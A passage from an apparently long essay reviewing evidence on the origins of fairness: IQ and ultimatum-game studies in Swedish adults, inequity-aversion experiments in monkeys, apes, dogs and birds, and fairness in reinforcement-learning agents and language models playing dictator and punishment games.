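Genes could also affect rejections indirectly, for example through a quick temper or a strong wish for others' respect. We would expect a dislike of unfair offers to be heritable whether people inherited a concept of fairness or only simpler drives like those Byrnes describes.

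### Whether more intelligent people are fairer

If concern for fairness comes with general intelligence, we might expect more intelligent people to show more of it. Sandewall (2009), in *Preferences and skills*, tested this with 895 Swedish adults recruited from the same research project as Wallace's twins. They took a 20-minute intelligence test and played the ultimatum game for 100 kronor, about $17 at the time. Everyone made an offer and stated which offers they would accept.

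| Out of 100 kronor | All 895 people | Top 5% of the population in IQ | Top 1% of the population in IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 48.6 | 48.0 | 47.3 |
| Average minimum they would accept | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.7 |

Intelligence made no significant difference to offers. But little can be inferred about motives from the offers in this experiment, because even a proposer who cared only about money should have offered half. Nearly half of the responders would have refused 40 kronor, so a proposer earned 50 on average by offering half and only 31 by offering 40.

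More intelligent people were slightly more willing to accept a low offer. An IQ one standard deviation (15 points) higher was associated with a minimum acceptable offer about 3 kronor lower. Even so, people in the top 1% of intelligence refused anything below about 28 kronor on average, although accepting would have given them more money. The 18 people who played exactly as textbook theory predicts, making tiny offers and refusing none, were not significantly more intelligent than everyone else. Sandewall concludes that misunderstanding the game is not why people reject unfair offers, and that intelligence is not the main way genes affect rejections.

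This agrees with the small correlation that Calvillo and Burgeno found between cognitive reflection and accepting offers. Sandewall also cites an experiment by Jörg Oechssler and colleagues in which reflective people rejected unfair offers about as often as impulsive people did. Giving people 24 hours to reconsider a rejection didn't significantly change the result when they played for money. Anger may lead people to reject an offer, but they apparently stand by the decision after calming down.

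Results from other games are mixed. In one study that Sandewall cites, people who betrayed their partner in a prisoner's dilemma had IQs about one standard deviation higher than those who cooperated. In another, where players moved in turn, more intelligent people were more likely to return both cooperation and betrayal. They may be better at matching their behaviour to the situation without being any more or less fair-minded. Knowledge can matter too. Natural Rationality lists economists and economics students among those who play closer to the selfish prediction, though selfish people may be more likely to study economics.

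These findings count against a simple version of the moral reasoning view, in which people become fairer as they reason better. They count less against a version in which everyone of normal intelligence can already see that an equal split is fair, and extra ability adds nothing. They also can't show what intelligence would do by itself, because everyone in Sandewall's study, from the least to the most intelligent, had the same evolutionary history and had grown up among other people. A concern for fairness appeared at every level of ability, as we would expect if those shared conditions produce it.

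### Which parts look inherited

Resentment of a smaller share is the part of fairness most likely to be inherited in some form. It appeared in all seven societies that Blake and colleagues studied, and individual differences in rejecting low offers are partly genetic. But people may inherit something much simpler than a concept of fairness. A tendency to compare one's reward with better ones in view, plus anger at whoever prevents one from getting them, could produce most of what researchers have observed. Alternatively, children in every society might learn to resent smaller shares because accepting them has bad results everywhere.

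Refusing to take more than others seems to depend more on learning. The child has to give something up, and the refusal usually appears years later and was missing among children in four of the seven societies. Standards such as merit and need also vary, as do adults' ideas about which offers are insulting. Byrnes's theory predicts roughly this pattern, since anger at a greedy partner needs little teaching, while approval makes children want whatever the people around them admire. Engelmann and Tomasello's experiments don't fit the pattern neatly, because children who had worked together gave up a larger share at three rather than eight. Their readiness to treat a partner as an equal might be an inherited response to working together that games with windfalls don't bring out. To find out, researchers would have to run the collaborative experiments in societies such as the four where children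 kept the larger share.

Infants' expectations are the hardest to interpret. Four-month-olds have had little time to learn customs, but one-year-olds in Sweden and Kenya already seem to expect different things. Studying Samburu infants at four months could help explain the difference. If they expected equal shares at that age and inequality a year later, their upbringing would have overridden an early and perhaps inherited expectation. If they never expected equal shares, Swedish infants probably learn that expectation from the people around them.

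## Do other animals object to unfair treatment?

The children and adults in these studies are all human, so comparing them can't show whether a sense of fairness requires human evolution. Other animals offer a further test because many live in groups and cooperate, but they have different evolutionary histories and no parents who tell them to share. According to Ritov and colleagues, Aristotle thought that animals lack fairness because they lack speech, and people kept speculating for more than 2,000 years before anyone ran an experiment.

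### Cucumbers and grapes

Brosnan and de Waal published the first experiment in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). They tested brown capuchins, a species of monkey that shares food unusually readily. These monkeys had at least two years' practice at bartering. An experimenter gave a monkey a small granite rock as a token, then held out an open hand. The monkey got a piece of food if it put the token in the hand within a minute.

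Two monkeys sat in adjoining compartments with mesh between them, so each could see what the other got. They took turns, starting with the partner, until each had had 25 chances to exchange a token. The tested monkey always got cucumber in return for its token, but the other side varied:

| Condition | What happened on the partner's side |
|---|---|
| Equality | The partner exchanged a token for cucumber |
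| Inequality | The partner exchanged a token for a grape |
| Effort control | The partner got a grape without giving a token |
| Food control | There was no partner, and the experimenter put a grape in the empty compartment |

Capuchins choose grapes over cucumber at least 90% of the time, but they readily work for cucumber when nothing better is around. In a newspaper report, *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes*, Talan (2003) says that the monkeys completed 95% of exchanges of a token for food when both they and a partner got cucumber, and 60% when the partner got a grape instead. They refused most often when the partner got the grape for nothing. In about half of the failed exchanges, the monkey didn't return the token. In the rest, it handed over the token but wouldn't take or eat the cucumber. Some monkeys threw the token or the food out of the chamber.

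Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins judge a reward by comparing it with what others get, and that inequity aversion therefore began early in primate evolution. But only five monkeys, all female, completed the experiment. In preliminary tests, males had not reacted when a partner got a grape.

### Disappointment without comparison

Like the children who refused a small share even without a partner, a monkey that can see a grape may lose interest in cucumber no matter who gets the grape. The food control tests this disappointment explanation by placing the grape in an empty compartment. Only a monkey that compares itself with its partner should refuse cucumber more often when the partner eats the grape than when no one gets it.

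In the 2003 experiment, the monkeys refused much more often in the food control, where grapes went to an empty compartment, than in the equality condition, so a grape could make them refuse cucumber even without a partner. But Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that over a session, refusals became less frequent in the food control, as if the monkeys were getting used to it, and more frequent when a partner got grapes for nothing.

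Five monkeys are too few to establish this. If each monkey were equally likely to refuse more often or less often over time, the chance that all five would change in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Even a perfectly consistent result couldn't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* describes a follow-up by Megan van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal, who tested 13 capuchins and changed the procedure to rule out greed and frustration. They again found that monkeys objected to a partner's better deal. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) describes another group's experiment, in which capuchins accepted cucumber as often when their partner ate grapes as when it ate cucumber.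 Monkeys refused more often if they had got used to eating grapes themselves. However, the monkeys in this experiment did not have to work for their food, and defenders of the original result think that animals object to unequal rewards only when they have worked for them.

#### Disappointment with the experimenter

An animal might also be disappointed in the person handing out the food. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this with chimpanzees, who always got the worse food. Some received it from a person and others from a machine, while the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room. The chimpanzees refused more often when a person delivered the food, but a partner's presence made no difference. They seemed to expect better food from a human who clearly had some to give.

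Oberliessen and Kalenscher reply that such a chimpanzee may still feel unfairly treated but blame the experimenter instead of its partner. They add that, under this explanation, the chimpanzee must have the fairly sophisticated thought that the experimenter could have done better. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that chimpanzees have grievances, but a chimpanzee that reacts the same way when no other chimpanzee is present isn't comparing shares, so its grievance isn't inequity aversion.

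### The 2024 meta-analysis

An experiment with five or ten animals can easily give a misleading result by chance. Ritov and colleagues therefore asked researchers for their original records and analysed them together. They included experiments in which one animal could accept or refuse a reward while a partner got the same or better treatment. The combined data covered 23 studies and 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows.

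In three comparisons, they estimated how much a condition changes an animal's odds of refusing. The percentages below are derived from those estimates. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Trials compared | Change in the odds of refusal | p-value |
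|---|---|---|
| A partner got better treatment, against all other trials | 29% higher | 0.09 |
| Better food was on display or a partner ate it, against trials with neither | 67% higher | 0.03 |
| A partner got better treatment, against trials in which better food was on display but no partner got a better deal | No change | 0.99 |

If an animal normally refuses 10% of the time, a 29% increase in its odds of refusing would raise that rate to about 13%, and a 67% increase would raise it to about 16%.

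The third comparison is the most important because it separates inequity aversion from disappointment. The first can't, since an animal whose partner gets a grape also sees a grape it doesn't get. The third uses only trials in which a better reward is visible, and compares refusals when a partner gets it with refusals when no partner does. On average, it made no difference whether a partner got the reward. In similar experiments with humans, a partner's better reward does increase refusals beyond the effect of disappointment, so the procedure can detect inequity aversion.

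Partners could still have some effect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from odds of refusing about a third lower to about 40% higher. A partner might therefore change a 10% refusal rate to anywhere from 7% to 14%. For capuchins alone, the third comparison included only 30 monkeys from three studies. Their estimated odds of refusing were 39% higher with a better-treated partner, but the estimate was so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. The famous capuchin result is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted.

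#### What the analysis leaves out

Ritov and colleagues obtained data from 23 of 30 eligible studies. Only one of the seven missing studies had reported inequity aversion, so including them would probably not have reversed the result. The team planned the first comparison before collecting the data but added the other two later, so those are more tentative. Engelmann, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier argued that disappointment explains chimpanzees' refusals, but the advance plan limited how much anyone's expectations could affect the first comparison.

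Combining many species could also hide a reaction in one of them, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the species that earlier studies had reported to be inequity averse. They again found no significant effect of having a better-treated partner. They couldn't test every factor that might matter. Other studies have linked refusals to sex, personality and how long two animals have lived together.

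The largest gap in the analysis is that it covers only one kind of task, leaving out experiments in which animals work together for food or choose between an equal and an unequal division. Oberliessen and Kalenscher list several experiments in which rats, capuchins or macaques preferred the option better for a partner. But an animal may prefer to feed a companion without caring whether their shares are equal.

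#### Bonobos and the machine

A later experiment with bonobos, a species closely related to humans, suggests the opposite. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) first repeated an earlier token experiment, with both kinds of food always in view. In the combined data from nine bonobos, the odds of completing an exchange were 3.25 times as high when both animals got the same food as when the partner got something better. But the experiment had no condition without a partner, so disappointment could still explain the difference.

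Radovanović and colleagues then repeated Engelmann's experiment with six bonobos, half of whom got their food from a person and half from a machine. With the machine, the bonobos refused food most often when a partner was there to get the better food. Inequity aversion predicts this, and disappointment with a human can't explain it. With the person, however, a partner's presence didn't increase refusals, although a person had also handed out the food in the first experiment. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation for this.

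The result is the best recent evidence for inequity aversion in another ape, but the part that rules out disappointment as the explanation comes from three bonobos. Other laboratories would need to find the same pattern in more animals before it could outweigh the meta-analysis.

### Dogs, wolves and dingoes

The meta-analysis includes no dog studies because most of them measure how long a dog keeps obeying instead of whether it accepts each reward. In the usual task, two dogs from the same household sit side by side while a person asks each in turn for a paw. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, report that a dog who gets bread keeps giving its paw when its partner gets sausage. A dog who gets nothing while its partner gets food soon stops giving its paw and shows signs of stress, such as yawning and licking its lips.

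Dogs that got no reward kept giving their paw for longer when they had no partner than when a partner was rewarded, which suggested that they stopped because of the partner's reward. Researchers have replicated this result several times. Wolves react in a similar way when the task is to press a buzzer, so domestication probably isn't the cause.

However, the condition without a partner may have been misleading. To copy the movements of feeding a second dog, the experimenter lifted a piece of food, moved it towards the empty place and put it back in the bowl. A dog might take this as a sign that the food was still available and keep trying. In a more recent experiment, researchers put a cardboard box in the partner's place and dropped food into it. The 20 pet dogs showed no inequity aversion overall. Ten gave up sooner next to a rewarded dog than next to an empty place, but those ten gave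 up about as soon when the food went into the box, so they were probably not reacting to another dog's better treatment.

Some evidence still suggests that the partner matters. In one of the earlier experiments, dogs spent less time near their partner and less time eating together after unequal sessions than after equal ones. Disappointment alone does not obviously explain why a dog would avoid its partner.

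Training may also affect the results. *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs and dingoes* (McAuliffe, 2021) used a task that required no training. An experimenter put food on two plates and called the animals, who could walk up to their own plate or stay where they were. After 15 rounds in which both animals got food, the tested animal's plate was empty for up to 15 more. In these unrewarded rounds, the 72 dogs approached about nine times on average and the 11 dingoes about six times. Neither species stopped sooner when the partner was still getting food. Dogs therefore clearly respond to whether they get something themselves, but there is only weak evidence that they object to another dog getting more.

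### Parrots and crows

Parrots and crows are a useful comparison because they solve difficult problems with brains that evolved separately from those of primates. Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019), in *Parrots do not show inequity aversion*, tested African grey parrots and three species of macaw with the token task. Great green macaws, like the capuchins, exchanged fewer tokens when a partner got better food than when both got the same. They exchanged about as few when the better food went into an empty compartment, so the drop is not clear evidence of inequity aversion. The other species showed no clear sign of it either.

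Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, got a similar result with four young kea, a parrot from New Zealand. The birds kept exchanging tokens when their partner got better food or got food for nothing. They slowed down when they got no food themselves, but they slowed about as much without a partner as with one. Heaney and colleagues also point out a problem with an earlier report of inequity aversion in crows and ravens. Those birds refused more often when a partner got better food, but they refused even more often when they saw the better food and had no partner.

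Both parrot studies relate their results to the proposal that inequity aversion evolved to protect cooperation. Kea are very social but don't appear to cooperate much in the wild. The other parrots do cooperate, but mainly with a lifelong mate, and they would lose more by looking for a fairer mate than by accepting a small share. This fits the partner-choice theory well, since partner choice can't favour fairness in animals that rarely change partners.

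However, nobody has specified in advance how much cooperation a species needs before it should object to unequal treatment. For example, gorillas cooperate with unrelated gorillas, yet researchers have counted their lack of inequity aversion as support for the proposal because gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees. If researchers can change the required level after each experiment, few results could count against the proposal. The meta-analysis is a more serious problem for it, because clearly cooperative species such as chimpanzees and capuchins showed no significant effect either.

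### Refusals that increase inequality

Even if a monkey refused cucumber because its partner had a grape, the refusal would make their shares less equal, because the partner would keep the grape. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer removes the difference because both players then get nothing.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the cucumber is worth 1 to the monkey, the partner's grape is worth 3, and α, the dislike of being behind, is 1. If the monkey accepts the cucumber, it is behind by 2, and the outcome is worth 1 − 2, or −1. If it refuses, it is behind by 3 and has nothing, which is worth −3. More generally, if the monkey's food is worth x and the partner's is worth a larger amount y, then

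value of accepting − value of refusing = [x − α(y − x)] − [−αy] = x(1 + α)

Under the formula, a monkey always gains by accepting the cucumber, so it would never refuse. The more it disliked having less than the other monkey, the more it would want the cucumber. The formula therefore can't explain the refusals that made animal inequity aversion famous.

Anger might explain these refusals better. Oberliessen and Kalenscher compare the token task to the impunity game, in which a responder can reject an offer but the proposer keeps their share regardless. People often reject unfair offers in this game, although doing so costs them money and punishes nobody. A monkey could also throw away cucumber in protest. In the wild, such a protest might lead a partner to share more or end a bad partnership, but in the laboratory the experimenter hands out the same rewards on the next turn. To find out whether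 an animal will give up a reward to prevent an unequal division, researchers need a task in which refusing also takes away the partner's reward.

### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave 11 chimpanzees such a task, the same reduced ultimatum game that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had used with people. The proposer chose between two trays, each with a dish of raisins for each animal, and pulled the chosen tray halfway towards the cages. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat. If the responder did nothing for a minute, the experimenter took all the raisins away.

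One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The results for this 8:2 offer were very different from those for people:

| Proposer's other option | 8:2 offers that chimpanzees refused | 8:2 offers that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | 5% | 44% |
| 2:8 | 7% | 27% |
| 10:0 | 14% | 9% |

Chimpanzees rarely refused offers, and the small differences between their refusal rates could be due to chance. They never refused a 5:5 or 2:8 offer. Proposers chose 8:2 over 5:5 three quarters of the time, which was sensible because responders would accept almost anything.

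The chimpanzees could see what their partner would get. In a separate test, each chimpanzee was alone and had to look into the dishes on the partner's side, choose the better tray for that position, and walk round to eat from it. They chose correctly more often than chance. They could also get angry about food. In an earlier experiment, the same animals had tantrums or made aggressive displays in 40% of the trials in which they lost food to another chimpanzee or had it taken from them, compared with less than 2% of trials in the ultimatum game.

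One flaw in the test was that responders found it hard not to pull a rod within reach. Partly for this reason, they refused only 44% of offers that gave them nothing. They might also have accepted unfair offers that they objected to. But poor self-control would not explain why they stayed so calm.

#### The opposite result

Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, including de Waal and Brosnan, reached the opposite conclusion in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (2013). A chimpanzee chose between two tokens for different divisions of food. National Geographic reports that one gave both animals the same amount and the other gave five pieces to the chooser and one to the partner. Choosers favoured the equal token when the partner had to hand it to the experimenter before anyone could eat. They preferred the selfish token when the partner had no part in the exchange, as in the dictator game.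 Young children behaved similarly, and Proctor and colleagues took the results as evidence that human fairness has a long evolutionary history.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Joan Silk disagreed in a letter, *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*. Nobody had taught the partners that they could refuse, and none did. The proposers therefore had no clear reason to expect a refusal, so it is uncertain whether the chimpanzees were playing an ultimatum game at all. The sample was also small. National Geographic reported that it consisted of three pairs and that only two of the four proposers chose the equal token more often than chance.

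Jensen and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about responders, because their chimpanzees had a clear way to refuse and sometimes used it. Proctor and colleagues' experiment raises the possibility that chimpanzees share more when they need a partner's help. If so, this is still evidence of instrumental rather than intrinsic fairness, because the same chimpanzees preferred the selfish token when the partner had no power over the outcome.

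#### Power and competition

Later experiments support this interpretation. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), responders could sometimes get food from another source instead of accepting an offer. Proposers made fairer offers when responders had this alternative, and responders used it to reject unequal offers. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only one offer. The chimpanzees raised their offers over the course of the experiment.

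Bargaining theory predicts both results, because alternatives and competing offers strengthen the responder's position. Chimpanzees apparently respond to these incentives without language or moral principles, and perhaps without caring about equality. Their behaviour therefore supports the claim that bargaining can make many kinds of agent share more fairly, but it is little evidence that such agents come to value fairness for its own sake.

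### Human adaptation or a threshold of intelligence

If other animals don't object to unequal treatment as such, one explanation is that the objection evolved in humans, whose ancestors depended heavily on partners outside the family. Another is that other animals aren't intelligent enough. According to Ritov and colleagues, a monkey could see the grape as an injustice only if it remembered how the experimenter treated both monkeys, compared this with a standard such as equality, realised that the experimenter could have treated them alike, and concluded that the experimenter had wronged it. Many animals may lack the memory or reasoning ability for this. If this second explanation is right, any social species would develop a sense of fairness if it became intelligent enough, and humans are the only one that has.

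The absence of inequity aversion in other species fits both explanations, because humans are both unusually intelligent and unusually cooperative. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to study species that are intelligent but not very cooperative, or the reverse. Orangutans are intelligent but spend much of their time alone. If they reliably objected when a partner was treated better, that would suggest that intelligence is enough without a history of close cooperation. Similar objections from a less intelligent species whose members depended on unrelated partners who could leave would favour the evolutionary explanation. The few orangutans that researchers have tested showed no inequity aversion, but this doesn't refute the idea that a sense of fairness appears above some threshold of intelligence, because orangutans may be below it.

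Even firm evidence of inequity aversion in bonobos wouldn't settle the question. Bonobos are both intelligent and cooperative, so the aversion could come from either trait. Such evidence would show that the human response isn't unique, and might mean that it goes back to a common ancestor of humans and bonobos.

Researchers could also test whether a single group of animals has every ability that a sense of fairness requires. Jensen and colleagues' chimpanzees could see what a partner stood to get, and Ritov and colleagues cite evidence that chimpanzees can compare what happened with what might have happened. This suggests that chimpanzees lack the motivation to care about fairness more than the intelligence. But an animal might have each ability and still be unable to combine them when food is in front of it.

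A better test would reward chimpanzees for using the whole comparison. For instance, they might get food for picking out the person who gave a partner more when an equal division was possible. If they learned to do this with new people and new foods, but still accepted unequal treatment as calmly as disappointing food, a lack of understanding could not explain their behaviour, and the difference would be in what they cared about. If chimpanzees failed the test, and children began to refuse smaller shares at about the age when they could pass it, the threshold reading would gain support.

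Many infants look longer at unequal divisions well before they can reason as the monkey would have to. This is some evidence that a sense of fairness doesn't require high intelligence, but noticing an unequal division takes less understanding than concluding that someone has wronged you. Animal experiments also can't rule out that a sense of fairness requires more intelligence than apes have, because humans are the only animals known to have that much.

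## Do artificial learning systems become fair?

Artificial learning systems avoid one limit of animal experiments, because their designers decide what they learn from and what rewards them. Some artificial agents start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error, without human text to copy. If these agents become fair, the cause must be the game they play, the learning method or the reward. Language models can do far more, but they learn from text by people who already have a sense of fairness. Agents trained without human text are therefore a more direct test of whether general intelligence leads to fairness, although the ones researchers have studied are not very intelligent.

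### Agents rewarded only for their own share

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, had pairs of simulated players repeat the ultimatum game, taking turns as proposer. The sum to be split was 1, and proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Responders chose one of these amounts as the least they would accept. A player's only reward was its own share.

The players used Q-learning, in which a learner keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. The situation was what the two players had done in the previous round. With nine situations and three actions, each table contained 27 numbers. After each round, a player updated the number for the action it had just taken:

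new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (reward + d × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate a determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and d determines how much future rewards count. When a was 0.1 and d was 0.9, most proposers came to offer half and most responders came to demand it, although nothing rewarded equality. When d was 0.1, they settled on 0.3. When a was 0.9, new experience replaced old too quickly for fair division to become stable.

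A simple calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose one player is always the responder and d is 0.9. Accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9), or 3. Refusing once and then getting 0.5 in every later round is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. Refusing is worthwhile even if the proposer takes four rounds to give in. But if d is 0.1, accepting is worth 0.33 and refusing only 0.06. The better the low offer, the less a responder gains by refusing it, and the simulations became less fair as the low offer rose:

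| Low offer | Longest refusal worth making to get half (d = 0.9) | Fair choices in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 rounds | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | 6 rounds | About 80% |
| 0.45 | None | About half |

Each pair settled into a pattern early and kept to it. In some pairs, the responder held out for half until the proposer gave in, and in others the responder gave up first. The results were similar whether the players had fixed or random roles, and when 50 players in a line each played with their neighbours.

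However, the players had no option between 0.3 and 0.5. A responder who wanted more than 0.3 had to demand at least half, and some pairs might have settled on 0.4 if it had been available. The players also valued only their own payoffs, so their fairness was purely instrumental.

Without repeated play, a simple learner has little reason to refuse an unfair offer. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) analyses a single ultimatum game in which the proposer chooses between 5:5 and 8:2 and the responder accepts 8:2 with probability p. As in Yudkowsky's probabilistic rejection rule, the proposer does better by offering 5:5 only if p is below 5/8. But a responder offered 2 gets more by accepting than by refusing, so a learner that considers only the immediate effect of its own choices will raise p. Once p passes 5/8, the proposer does better by offering 8:2. To resist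 this, the responder has to consider how its refusals will change what the proposer learns.

Learning can also lead equally able agents to unequal outcomes, even without biased training data. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) identifies conditions under which this happens in a repeated bargaining game.

### Reputation and choice of partner

Generosity can benefit the giver through reputation, but a learner has to connect a reward it receives now with how it treated someone else earlier. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) uses two groups of Q-learners that decide whether to donate based on the recipient's group and reputation. The model assumes that agents attribute any donation they receive to their own most recent decision as a donor, so they don't face the difficult task of discovering that a good reputation brings donations.

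In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents see one another's recent actions and choose a partner for a social dilemma. An agent that betrays its partner gains immediately, but others may later avoid choosing it. Baumard, André and Sperber think this pressure made humans fair. But the agents choose whether to cooperate, not how to divide a sum, and an agent can't refuse a partner who chooses it. A closer test of their theory would let agents leave partners who offer too little.

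### Inequity aversion in the reward

Self-interested learners do worse when a group has to maintain something that everyone uses. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two simple video games. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have picked bare. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to cooperate in either game.

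Hughes and colleagues then built Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for having more or less than others into the reward. Because agents eat apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually counted for less.

A dislike of earning more than the others helped in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, where an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, it helped to have even one agent that disliked earning less. That agent could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

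The penalties helped partly because they came quickly. Greed does harm only later, when the apples run out, but inequality appears at once. When the researchers delayed the penalty for inequality, the benefit disappeared. A dislike of inequality can therefore help a learner that is bad at linking its actions to their later results, much as a firm dislike of cheating may have helped human ancestors who couldn't judge the risk of getting caught.

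The same researchers also built a version of the dictator game. One agent had all the apples in its room and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to an agent in another room. Agents that cared only about their own apples did not press the button. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed it significantly more often, even though they could only lose apples by doing so.

The selfish agents' behaviour is evidence that learning to pursue one's own reward doesn't automatically produce generosity towards the powerless. But their selfishness was almost inevitable, because they learned in the same game they were tested in. Losing apples would have trained away any initial tendency to give. To find out whether an agent has come to value fairness for its own sake, researchers need to test it in a situation it hasn't had the chance to learn from.

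#### Knowing how others are doing

Hughes and colleagues let agents see one another's rewards, which people can't do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this access. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then used what it had learned to estimate other agents' rewards from what it saw them do. For example, an agent that had earned a reward of 10 by walking through an open door could infer that another agent at the door was doing well.

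Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human ancestors predicted one another in a similar way and came to share some of each other's pain as a result. But the artificial agents' predictions gave them only information, and the researchers had to add a preference about how others were doing. Agents without this preference never learned to pull a lever that would leave them worse off but open the door for others.

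The agents' preferences made a large difference in Clean Up, a version of Hughes and colleagues' river game. The agents in the most productive group saw others' true rewards and valued the others' average outcome. They collected 1,530 apples between them, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group of inequity-averse agents using their own predictions collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. Valuing the group's average outcome therefore does not guarantee a fair division. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines the two preferences and finds that altruism encourages agents to contribute, while a preference for equality makes contributions mutual.

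Inequity aversion can also be destructive. In a harvesting game with seven agents, inequity-averse agents who could see others' true rewards either nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another, and their combined score was −1,935. None of the preferences adjusted for differences between agents, either. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as much as the others, all five still ate about the same number.

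*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) added a fairness reward to the ultimatum game with offers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Without this reward, players made the fair choice about 85% of the time. When it was large enough, almost every offer was fair. At moderate strengths, many responders became willing to accept 0.3, since proposers were offering half anyway.

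When players cared only about equality, responders demanded 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often. A demand for 0.8 left both players with nothing, which is also an equal division. An agent therefore has a reason to prefer a fair deal to no deal only if it also values its own share or the other player's.

#### Letting selection choose the motive

In these experiments, the designers chose what the agents would care about. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) left that choice to artificial evolution. Agents learned how to act during their lifetimes, while selection gradually changed how much other agents' rewards mattered to them.

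Theory predicts that altruistic motives won't evolve if agents meet at random and selection rewards only individual success. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two other arrangements. In one, cooperative agents played mainly with each other. In the other, all members of a group had the same social motives, and selection favoured motives that increased the group's total reward. They conclude that motives for cooperation can evolve if selection has a suitable structure. Fair players also spread more easily in Skyrms's cake model when players tend to meet others of their own type.

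In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who repeatedly chose whether to pay 1 to give the other player 2. When both players changed their strategies only to increase their own payoffs, just 6% of pairs ended up cooperating.

The researchers then changed one player's aim to reducing the gap between the players' payoffs when the gap was large, and increasing their total payoff when the gap was small. Most pairs then cooperated, even though the other player was still selfish. The fair-minded player sometimes cooperated at a loss, which let it reward the other player for cooperating.

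When players could also switch between the two aims, selfish learning was unstable in many games, but only if players changed aims more slowly than they changed strategies. If both changed at a similar pace, selfish learning won. Selection for individual success can therefore favour a learner that aims at fairness, as in Torsell's model. But the researchers supplied the fair-minded aim, so the result doesn't show that it would have arisen without them.

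The experiments with reward-trained agents support the bargaining explanation of fair behaviour. They provide no example of an agent that learned only from its own payoffs and came to value fairness for its own sake. However, an agent with a table of 27 numbers can't reflect on principles or imagine another's point of view, so its selfishness is weak evidence about what a much more intelligent agent would value.

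### Language models as dictators

Language models can discuss principles and points of view at length. In *Benevolent Dictators*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to play the dictator game. These included versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama that newer models have since surpassed. The researchers worded the instructions in ten ways and used each wording ten times, giving up to 100 answers per model in each condition.

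Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models didn't split it equally, they usually gave away more than half. The main exception was Qwen 2.5, which kept the larger share more often than the others.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Short, neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference for most models. The longer prompt from DeepSeek's own service made several models much more generous, including Gemini and GPT. Gemini also gave away more when the amount was larger, while people tend to give a smaller share. It was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

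A settled concern for fairness shouldn't depend on how someone abbreviates a currency. DeepSeek and Claude were more consistent, staying close to an equal split throughout. But even consistent answers are poor evidence of intrinsic fairness, because the models had no use for the money and, unlike a person, lost nothing by sharing it.

### Punishing unfair dictators

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would punish unfairness towards somebody else. A dictator divided 30 points with a recipient. An observer with 10 points could then reduce the dictator's earnings to zero, at a price of 0 to 9 points depending on the round. The observers were 1,159 people and 4,068 simulated participants, which the researchers created by giving four models different personas. The large number of simulated participants makes the estimates precise, but they describe only four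 models.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person would punish 30% of the time in some situation, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 95%.

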